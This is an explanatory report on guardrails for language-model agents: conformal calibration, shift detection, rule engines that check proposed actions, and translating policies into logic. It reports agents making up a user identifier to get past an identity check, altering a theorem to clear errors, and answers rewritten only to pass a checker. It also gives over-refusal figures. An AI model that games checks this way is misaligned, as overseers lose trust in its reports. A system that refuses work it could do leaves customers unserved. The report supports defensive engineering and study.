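Conformal calibration assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled all 200 scores, their values would give no clue to which one was new.

Unfamiliar products break this assumption. Suppose the 199 wrong prices were all for familiar products. If 40% of wrong prices for unfamiliar products pass, as in the earlier validator example, the shop lets through eight times as many of them as it intended and can't detect this from the calibration data.

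An agent that keeps trying until a price passes also breaks the assumption, so the 5% limit no longer holds. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) analyses how changing the model's settings after calibration can invalidate the cut-off.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how much less reliable conformal prediction becomes when the subject of multiple-choice exam questions changes. Their version returns a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. They calibrated it on one subject and tested it on another, for 272 pairs of subjects and 16 open models. With every model, the sets included the right answer well below 90% of the time on some pairs, and with several models this happened on more than half.

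Saeed and colleagues set a target of at most 10% errors among answered questions. They tested two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, on nine kinds of shifted input with three training runs each, which gives 27 tests per model.

| Rule for answering | 0.6B: tests over target | 0.6B: questions answered | 4B: tests over target | 4B: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability above a threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
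| Learned uncertainty score below a threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Conformal set contains a single option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |

The conformal sets guarantee only that the right answer is usually in the set, so their high error rate is not surprising. The learned score did better, perhaps because it accounted for the number of options. But no threshold could have made the smaller model useful on the two hardest tasks, sorting bank customers' requests and financial tweets. Even among the 5% of its answers with the highest confidence, 30% to 60% were wrong.

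### Repairing the threshold

Reweighting makes calibration cases count for more if they resemble the inputs now in use. Suppose 180 of the 199 known errors concern lamps and 19 concern chairs, but chairs now account for half of the errors. Each chair error should then count about 9.5 times as much as a lamp error. The cost is a smaller effective sample:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 360² ÷ 1,885 ≈ 69

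The shop's 199 errors now carry only as much information as 69 equally weighted ones.

Lin and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. This needs a batch of new questions, but not their answers. Reweighting usually improved coverage where the ordinary method had fallen short, but it also made the sets of options somewhat larger. The method relies on the model behaving in the same way on similar questions from both sources. It also cannot help with a kind of product that is missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples of it to give more weight to.

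Online recalibration moves the cut-off as results come in. For example, the shop could raise it by 0.019 for each wrong price that passed and lower it by 0.001 for each wrong price the validator blocked. These changes balance when 5% of wrong prices pass. The method does not need exchangeability, but someone has to find out which prices were wrong, including the blocked ones. It controls only the long-run average, and many errors can still pass just after a sudden change.

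*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a Sudoku system that uses a stronger checker to update its thresholds. It checked fewer moves than a system that checked every move and was almost as accurate. A shop gets feedback much more slowly, since it may take weeks of sales to reveal a bad price. Samani and Atkeson also advise checking a random sample of outputs even when a model is doing well, because otherwise nobody will notice if it gets worse.

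A shift detector raises an alarm when recent inputs or outputs differ from earlier ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, a detector that measured how far new inputs were from old ones caught 97% to 98% of domain changes, after about a dozen inputs. It almost never caught a change in how common each answer was, because each input still looked normal. A detector that counted the model's answers caught 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 inputs, but it raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of runs without a shift.

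An alarm indicates that something has changed, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Distance from familiar inputs was little or no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54. After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold. On exam questions, this cut the share of runs that exceeded the 10% error target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. A detector also needs several inputs before it can react, so it cannot protect the first customers who ask about a new product.

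### What to do with a held-back answer

Asking the user works when the user has the missing information. A customer can say which of two lamps they mean, but the system should not rely on them for the lamp's price. Some robot planners use conformal prediction sets to decide when to ask.

If a database or a supplier's website has the fact, the agent can retrieve it and try again. The new answer needs the same checks as the old one, because models sometimes add claims that their sources do not support. GPT-4, now an old model, did so in 9.3% of its RAGTruth answers, although it was given the relevant passages.

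Referring the question to an employee is worthwhile if

(employee's accuracy − agent's accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of the referral.

In the shop described earlier, charging $60 instead of $78 loses $324 a week. If an employee would be right 95% of the time and the agent 60%, referring the question to the employee saves about $113 a week on average, which justifies $30 of the employee's time. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the saving falls to $16, less than the $30, so the shop should let the agent answer.

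If a new product stays off sale for a day while it waits for a price, the shop loses about $112 in profit. A referral that saves $113 then no longer pays for itself in the first week, though it may eventually pay for itself if a wrong price would otherwise stay in place for more than a week.

Using a default when an answer is held back avoids the delay. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes controllers that keep the last valid setting when a call to the model fails. It treats hallucinations separately, because a hallucination provides a wrong setting instead of none. Holding back a doubtful answer turns a hidden error into a missing value, which the controller can already handle. In the shop, the old price of $80 is a good default until it goes out of date. If the supplier raises the cost to $90, the shop loses $10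 on every sale.

### When refusing does harm

A system that holds back answers is most likely to refuse people with unusual requests. In simulated streams of bank customers' requests, the thresholds in *SHIFT-JEV* made both models abstain every time, although the larger one would have sorted 56% of the requests correctly. This kept the error rate at zero but left all the work to staff.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the customer in the meantime. A question about exchange rates can wait until the next day, but a report of a stolen card can't, and blocking a card by mistake does less harm than refusing to act and leaving a stolen one active. The bank should therefore set a lower confidence threshold for acting on requests that might be urgent, and send the ones it still can't sort to a person who can block a card immediately.

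## Rule engines that check what a model proposes

A rule engine is a program that uses explicit rules or logic to decide whether to allow what a model proposes. If a caller asks to block a bank card, for example, the engine can check the bank's records to see whether the caller owns the card, which a confidence score cannot show. A rule engine needs no examples of past errors, and it is just as reliable on unusual requests, as long as the rules cover them and the relevant facts are on record.

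### The propose-and-check loop

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund.

1. The model proposes a tool call: refund $80 for order 1042 to this customer.
2. The rule engine looks up order 1042 in the shop's database, which is its trusted state.
3. It tests the rules. The order must belong to this customer, delivery must be at most 30 days ago, and total refunds must not exceed the amount paid.
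4. If every rule holds, the software pays the refund.
5. If a rule fails, the software blocks the call and returns the reason, such as "this order belongs to another customer". The model can then correct the order number or ask the customer for it.
6. After a fixed number of failures, the software passes the case to an employee.

*Guardian Angels in the Wild* applies a similar loop to whole plans, including commands to cars and insulin delivery systems. A validator checks the plan before any of it runs, and the agent can repair it only a limited number of times before it must escalate.

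The last step is easy to get wrong. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for an airline and a shop, using software that accepted the model's latest proposal after three failed attempts so that the conversation could continue. This was reasonable in an experiment because the paper counted any resulting violations. In a real shop, the same rule would approve any refund that an agent proposed three times.

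The loop catches an invented order number because the lookup finds nothing. An invented delivery date has no effect, because the engine reads the date from the database. But if the same customer recently bought another $80 lamp, a refund for the wrong lamp will pass every rule.

Rules can also cover what the agent has already done. For an airline agent, He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, express rules as formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One of them says that

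for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ with the same reservation number, and c′ found that no flight had been flown.

Another rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. It is meant to block amounts that the model hallucinated, since these have no such source.

The loop guarantees nothing if the checker is another language model. In Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues' *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), an agent writes down what should be true after its next action, acts, and has a prompted model check the result. On a travel-planning benchmark, 93.8% of its plans met all the hard constraints, such as staying within budget. That was better than earlier systems, but about one plan in 16 still broke at least one.

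### Soundness and success in Blocksworld

A checker is sound if it never approves a bad proposal, but the system succeeds only if the model also proposes a good one. Samani and Atkeson illustrate the difference with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The robot can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A validator simulates the plan, checks that each move is possible, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. If block A is on block B, a plan that starts by picking up B fails at the first step.

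In a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 planned solutions to 100 such problems. They tried the plans without a check, with GPT-4 as the judge of its own plans, and with a symbolic validator that explained each error. A robot that followed each checker's verdict would have done the following:

| Checker | Valid plans executed | Invalid plans executed | Nothing executed |
|---|---|---|---|
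| None | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| Symbolic validator | 88 | 0 | 12 |

GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans it judged, while the validator approved none. The validator's explanations also helped GPT-4 solve more than twice as many problems as before. On the other 12 problems, the system still approved no invalid plans, but it left the robot without a plan to carry out.

Soundness depends on the validator, its rules and its record of where the blocks are. Success also depends on the model. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being valid, then

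chance of success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 87% of the time. If the model lacks a fact it needs, p may be close to zero, and retrying will help little unless the reason given for the rejection includes that fact.

Models have become much better planners since GPT-4. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 29. The researchers also replaced every name in the problems with random strings, which makes a problem look unfamiliar without changing its structure. Across eight kinds of puzzle, this reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved from 205 to 152 out of 360, and the number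 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 245 to 231. The researchers checked every plan with a symbolic validator, which is unaffected by the names, because even a model that usually plans well can produce an invalid plan.

Nguyen, in *VerAct*, tested the same division of labour on constraints such as medication limits, spending thresholds and required earlier steps. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, a system that used symbolic rules to check the model's proposals succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. When language models did the checking, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the failures to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors.

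Code is good at both. Suppose a patient may take at most 4,000 mg of a painkiller in any 24 hours, and yesterday took 1,000 mg at 8:00, 13:00, 18:00 and 23:00. Another 1,000 mg at 7:00 today would bring the total to 5,000 mg, but by 8:30 the first dose would no longer count, so the total would be 4,000 mg. A short program will get this right every time if the record of doses is complete. However, tests made up of such limits favour symbolic checkers, so the result is weak evidence about rules that need interpretation.

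### Which requirements can code enforce?

Few companies have rules as complete as those of Blocksworld. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no requirements, and 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven had requirements precise enough to verify. A program can't enforce a ban on unsafe actions until someone decides which actions are unsafe. However, benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs.

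The researchers then went through the requirements for three agents and judged which ones code could enforce. They left out sentences that only gave information or described things the agent could not influence.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

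Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple measures:

- checking a tool's inputs, such as the owner of a ticket
- rejecting output that does not fit a required format
- having code, rather than the model, ask the user for confirmation
- showing a prewritten message instead of one the model composes.

The other five, all for the medical agent, involved the order of tool calls or the flow of information between them.

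Confirmations and prewritten messages can stop some made-up details that input checks miss. Before paying a refund, the shop's code could show the customer the name and photo of the lamp in the order. If a different lamp broke, the customer would probably notice the mistake. If code also writes the message that follows, the model can't invent a payment date in it.

The 74% comes from three agents, and language models wrote the medical requirements because no suitable benchmark existed, so the figure shouldn't be generalized to other companies. Hong and colleagues consider it conservative, since other techniques might enforce more of these requirements. But a company with vaguer policies could enforce fewer.

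Four kinds of requirement were hard to enforce. Some concerned tone, some required the agent to follow a procedure, and some needed common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. The fourth was the ban on hallucination, because something has to interpret a free-text claim before code can check it. The researchers suggest using a language model as a judge for this, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

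Even when a rule engine controls every tool, an agent can cost a company money by making a false statement, such as one about a refund it has no tool to pay. Hong and colleagues point to Air Canada, which had to pay a customer in 2024 after its chatbot misled them.

### Do rules stop agents from finishing their tasks?

People often object that guardrails make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues ran the three agents with and without enforcement, giving both versions the full policy in their prompts.

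| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Success rose in all four comparisons. The in-car and medical gains are unlikely to be chance, but the airline gains could be, since there were only 50 tasks. The medical gain also depends on the comparison. An agent with two generic tools instead of eight specific ones succeeded 64% of the time without enforcement, which could differ from 67% by chance. Based on the run records, the researchers suggest that enforcement helps because a blocked agent learns which rule it broke and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

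Sah and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their verifier stepped in during up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a rejection, agents completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never on the harder shop tasks. The extra checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Sah and colleagues used small open models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, which may be worse at acting on an explanation. Their verifier was also a prompted copy of the agent's model, so it could reject good actions or give misleading reasons. Many of the violations involved made-up information that a rule engine could have caught. The models made up a user's identifier to get past the identity check, and code can require that an identifier come from the customer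 or the database. Sah and colleagues propose such a check but did not test it.

Even a correct rejection can come too late. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and only then finds that the rules forbid the replacement it planned to book, blocking the new booking leaves the customer with no flight. *Soteria* therefore checks the whole plan before the agent acts. The agent writes the plan as a small program with branches, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through it. One plan looked up a reservation and cancelled it if the booking was less than a day old. The verifier rejected this plan before the agent had called any tool, because the plan never checked whether a flight had already been flown.

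A second check runs during execution, because the agent may depart from its plan. If this check blocks a call, the agent can return to the remaining steps of the plan. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four models. It broke none of the specified rules, while the alternatives they tested complied at most 93% of the time. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative.

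This approach suits work that follows standard procedures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that no common way of representing plans allows both complete checking in advance and open-ended planning. An agent given a new kind of task may have no procedure from which to build a plan the software can verify.

### Rules for uncertain facts

Some rules depend on facts that no database contains, such as whether a request is harmful. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, have a language model estimate these facts and leave the reasoning to rules. For each yes-or-no statement about a conversation, called a predicate, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False":

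probability of the predicate = P(True) ÷ [P(True) + P(False)]

ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, then combines the results. One rule says that a reply is an over-refusal if the context is harmless and the reply refuses to help. A user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refused. The model gave 0.621 to "the context is harmless" and 0.867 to "the reply refuses". ProbLog treats the two as independent and multiplies them:

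0.621 × 0.867 ≈ 0.54

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommended answering, and the chatbot did.

The multiplication is exact, but it assumes that the two predicates are independent, which may be wrong. If they tend to be true together, the probability that both hold could be as high as 0.621. If they tend not to be, it could be as low as 0.621 + 0.867 − 1 = 0.488, which is below the threshold. The inputs are also uncalibrated, so 0.867 does not mean that the model is right 86.7% of the time.

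Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, using a small model, Phi-3, to write the replies. A different language model graded the replies.

| Method | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers but refused 23 more safe requests. It is the better choice on this test if an unsafe answer is more than about twice as harmful as an unnecessary refusal.

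A rule engine can apply its rules correctly and still fail if the model's probability estimates are wrong. In one failure, a user asked how to get another person's official record, which the benchmark classes as unsafe. The model gave "the request is harmful" a probability of only 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" 0.107, so the rule engine calculated a risk of 0.006 and allowed the reply. Unlike with an ordinary judge, a developer can see which estimate was too low and add a predicate for requests about other people's records. The benchmark's label is debatable here, because the reply only directed the user to the relevant government office.

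PL-Guard also does not enforce its verdict. It passes a recommendation to the chatbot, which writes the final reply and may not follow it.

### Who decides what code can check?

Before a rule engine can check a model's output against a policy, someone has to separate the parts of the policy that code can check from those that need judgement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but determining whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that only searched for the word "conflict" would approve every disclosure containing that word.

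In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to separate conditions that code can check from those that need judgement, using 832 conditions from six sources. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 231 conditions from EU and US regulatory texts, however, Llama 3.1 labelled 145 as checkable by code and GPT-4o only 41. But on the operating rules of an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o wrongly labelled as checkable 71% of the conditions that needed judgement. The other three models did so for 29% to 62%, and a newer reasoning model for 92%.

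This error is dangerous because nobody reviews a condition that the system treats as settled by code. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so the field is not trusted state, and a check that looks like a simple database lookup would only confirm the agent's own claim.

The error rates for the credit agent come from only 24 conditions in a single system, and 20 of those combine a part that code can check with a part that needs judgement. If those 20 counted as checkable, only four would remain. The study is reasonable evidence that models can be overconfident about such rules, but the percentages could be very different for another agent.

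Asking several models helped only partly. All four agreed that code could check 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, but they were wrong about seven of those. Rhodes therefore had a model write each check and then tested it. Each check had to use fields that the agent could not write to, change its result when those fields changed in a relevant way, and give the same result when the record was reworded. Twenty conditions passed, three of them wrongly. The tests lowered the error rate only from 17% to 15% and left about half as many conditions for code to handle.

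Rhodes argues that people cannot sort every condition while an agent is running. A shop with a few dozen rules can instead sort them once in advance, as Hong and colleagues did by hand, and again when a policy changes.

### Incomplete rules, over-blocking and upkeep

Many rule engines allow whatever no rule forbids. If a shop caps discounts at 30% but has no rule about gifts, an agent that cannot sell a lamp at half price may add a second lamp for free. Retries make this more likely, because each rejection prompts the agent to try something else. The shop can instead block every action that no rule permits. This would block the free lamp, but also harmless actions that nobody anticipated, which are likely to be common in new situations.

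*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often a checker with incomplete knowledge blocks valid commands. A program checked 9,930 computer commands for 482 tools before they ran. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking the grammar and whether the tool existed caught half of the invalid commands and never blocked a valid one. Every valid command that was blocked failed a check of its options against the tool's help text, which does not always list them all. When the program could abstain if unsure, it blocked only 7.0% of the valid commands and still caught 95.8% of the invalid ones.

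Making a vague rule enforceable can also cause over-blocking. Hong and colleagues suggest that an airline could replace "do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" with a rule that blocks compensation until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back" and doesn't know the required word.

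Writing the rules takes expertise as well as time. Hong et al. left out ten enforceable medical rules, such as the right dosage units for different drugs, because they had no medical expert. He et al. had a language model draft their rules, but then compared the draft with the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing rules by hand. The task is much larger for regulated companies. Rhodes cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations, thousands of which can apply to one firm.

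Rules also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the engine, it will reject valid refunds. *Soteria* stops when a tool returns a result that its specification rules out, which can reveal outdated assumptions about the tool but not an outdated refund policy. Staff can find rules that are too strict by reading the rejections, but to find missing rules they also have to examine a sample of the actions that passed.

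## Translating language into logic that can be checked

A rule engine can block a refund for an opened lamp, but it cannot check a chatbot's sentence "You can still send that lamp back" until a person or a program turns the sentence into values the engine can compare. Checking the chatbot's answers takes two translations. The first turns the written policy into formal rules, once and in advance, so a person can check the result. The second turns each answer into formal claims every time the chatbot replies. Language models can do both, but they make mistakes in both.

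### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the shop's policy is "Refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened". A translator might choose three variables:

- **days**, the number of days since delivery
- **opened**, which is true or false
- **refund**, which is true if the customer is entitled to a refund.

The policy then becomes

refund ↔ (days ≤ 30 and not opened),

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false.

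The translator has made choices that the sentence leaves open. The 30 days might run from purchase instead of delivery. The shop might refund opened lamps that turn out to be faulty. In that case the formula is too strict, because an unopened box is enough to get a refund but isn't required.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived 12 days ago and asks to return it, and the chatbot promises a refund. The exchange translates into one premise, days = 12, and one claim, refund = true. A satisfiability solver, which determines whether any values of the variables make a set of formulas true together, can check the claim. The kind used here, an SMT solver, also handles arithmetic. The software runs the solver twice, once with the claim and once with its negation.

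| Premises | Can the claim be false? | Can the claim be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| days = 12 | Yes, if opened | Yes, if unopened | Undetermined |
| days = 12, opened = false | No | Yes | Valid |
| days = 12, opened = true | Yes | No | Contradicted |

The solver can't determine whether the chatbot's promise holds because the customer never mentioned the box. Its two solutions differ in the value of "opened", so the chatbot can ask the customer whether the box has been opened.

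### A correct proof of a wrong answer

Suppose the customer adds, "I took it out of the box but never switched it on." A language model might treat an unused lamp as unopened and write opened = false. From that input, the solver correctly proves that the customer is entitled to a refund, and the software approves a refund that the policy forbids. The log contains a complete proof, so staff have little reason to suspect a mistake.

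An error in translating the policy does more damage because it affects every answer. If the translator drops the exception, the rule becomes refund ↔ days ≤ 30, and the software approves a refund for every opened lamp returned within 30 days.

Even if both translations are perfect, the conclusion can be wrong if a premise is false. A customer may claim that the box is sealed when it isn't, and the solver cannot check this, so the shop has to inspect the lamp.

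### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has offered all its customers a system of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the descriptions of the variables matter most for accurate translation. If the variable for an employee's length of service is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert two years into 24 months. A better description gives the unit and explains the conversion.

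Several language models translate each answer independently, and a solver checks whether their translations mean the same thing. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe the default, in which all three models must agree. If they don't, the system reports the translation as ambiguous. It can also report that the premises contradict the rules, or that it could not translate the text.

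One of their examples shows what the solver adds. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. In low season, a senior with $35.40 seems to be 35 cents short. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each, and each credit counts as a dollar towards admission, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, agreed with a chatbot that the money was not enough. The solver found that with 15 credits the visit costs $35.34, which the senior can afford.

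The system returns findings but does not block anything, so the company's own software has to act on them. A verdict of "valid" covers only the parts of the text that the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may find the claim valid. It should list the fake note as untranslated, which a careful developer would treat as a warning.

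### What the 99% counts

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the research paper, the figure above 99% is something else, which An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

In a test, the system checked each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times, making 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them, so its soundness was 99.4%. Soundness counts only wrong approvals against a checker, so one that approved nothing would score 100%.

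| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Flawed answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agreeing | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Three translations, two agreeing | 191 | 14 | 93.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |

With three agreeing translations, the system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. It withheld approval from 89% of all answers, either because they conflicted with the policy or because it could not reach a verdict. It classified 42.4% of all answers correctly.

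An and colleagues chose soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how often any given request will end in a wrong approval. A customer who has just received an approved answer needs the error rate among approved answers, which was 5.6%, or about 1 in 18, for the system and 7.6% for the judges. Because these rates are fairly close, much of the system's advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers.

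The test used policies that language models had translated and nobody had corrected. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. Correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. Only about a third of these test cases were kept separate from the correction work, so the improvement may partly come from fixing the rules for known cases. The process also revealed a typical mistake. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, for example for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into absolute rules that contradicted each other.

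A language model can resolve an undecided answer by rewriting it using the solver's feedback. On corrected policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Because the system judged its own results, some of the gain may come from answers that pass the check without being more accurate. On 14 questions that the documents did not answer, the system eventually approved one reply, while three judges agreed to approve nine. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

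### Checking claims against records

Many claims depend on a record rather than a policy. Software can turn "This lamp costs us $50" into a subject, a property and a value, then look up the cost in a knowledge base (a store of structured facts). A matching value supports the claim, and a different value contradicts it. If there is no record, the claim is undetermined, unless the knowledge base is supposed to be complete. For example, the shop's own order database should contain every order, so a missing order number is good evidence that the order does not exist, but a missing supplier proves very little because the shop may not have a record of every supplier.

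*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, a system that helps a court-approved expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. It runs on a local computer for confidentiality and uses a small language model fine-tuned on 899 old reports. Before the model writes, a logic program checks that the input is sufficient. For example, it might require the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage.

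After the model writes a section, HAIMEDA compares it with the source material. It uses pattern matching to extract dates, numbers and identifiers from both texts. It accepts 03.11.2024 as the same date as 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO if the source contains BF-1HTJ0. Free text can't be checked this exactly, so the system scores how similar each statement is to the source, mainly by shared words and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

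| What the system checks | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logic | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity | 72% | 65% |

Each component went through 100 test runs on material from real reports, some of it correct, some with planted errors and some with information removed. The exact comparison's 83% detection rate also depends on whether the patterns find the right value in the text, which is itself a translation step. Similarity is a weaker check because an invented statement can be worded much like a true one. Detection rates also don't show how often the checks flagged correct text, which matters to an expert who has to review every flag.

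HAIMEDA reduced the time spent on a report by 30%, but this result comes from one expert who wrote three reports with it and three without. Writing time fell by half because a model drafted the text, and research time fell by a third, but review time doubled because the expert had to check the draft.

### How often automatic translation goes wrong

Valid syntax is weak evidence that a translation has the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites an older benchmark in which over 96% of translations into a planning language had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

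*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent based on GPT-5.2 could translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of the translations, 87.2% were valid Lean code, but two language model judges found that only 57.7% kept the original meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Giving the agent Lean's error messages helped it produce more valid translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning, which can happen when an agent removes an error by changing the theorem.

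Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, each made in a single attempt, compared with 21% of its own. A review of the 54 well-formed translations that were rejected found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work, although its earlier verdicts had agreed well with people's.

Access rules are simpler than theorems, and even open models can translate them well. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about who may do what in a computer system. Constrained decoding kept every output in the required format, and 95.7% of the translations were faithful to the original sentence.

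Laws are harder to translate into logic. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, covers 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Among the rules that no repair attempt fixed, common problems were concepts missing from the vocabulary, nested conditions, and exceptions like the shop's "unless the item was opened". *NeuroSTAR* (2026) identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to translating driving law.

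Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book, or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation, so a translation that differs from the reference answer is not always wrong. The same access rules that were 95.7% faithful matched the reference exactly for only 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on the dataset.

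### Catching mistranslations

Structural checks are easy to run but miss most errors of meaning. For example, a sentence may let a user see a patient's medical identifier, while its formal translation grants access to the whole record. The translated rule is well formed, so a structural check can miss the error. When Habib and colleagues planted such errors in an earlier system's output, five structural tests caught only 9.2% of them.

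Comparing several translations, as Amazon does, catches errors that vary between models but misses errors that all the models share. Checking whether sampled answers agree has the same limitation.

Back-translation turns a formal rule back into ordinary language. Habib and colleagues had a language model judge whether the original sentence supported the back-translation. This check and a few simple rules flagged 10.5% of sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If reviewers had corrected all 26, five errors would have remained in the 714 sentences.

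Amrollahi and colleagues translated the back-translation into logic again, then used an SMT solver to search for any case in which the two formal versions differ. Without repairs, the versions were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Having a model find and correct the faulty step raised this to as much as 95%. But equivalent versions can both contain the same error. If the first translation drops "unless the item was opened", the back-translation will read "refunds within 30 days", and the second formal version will match the first. A separate program that compared the wording found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed, though it was unreliable on legal text.

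A check that doesn't depend on a language model can avoid making the same errors as the model that wrote the translation. FOL-Proof uses a hand-written grammar of English to derive a sentence's possible meanings, and a solver accepts a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. On three sets of reasoning questions, a logic program answered only when the translation of every sentence had passed. All its answers were right, but it answered just 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions. The sentences were simple and artificial, and real policies would probably cause more abstentions. The grammar can also allow a reading that few people intend. It accepted "No A is B" as a meaning of "Some A is not B", which could turn "Some lamps are not refundable" into a ban on all lamp refunds.

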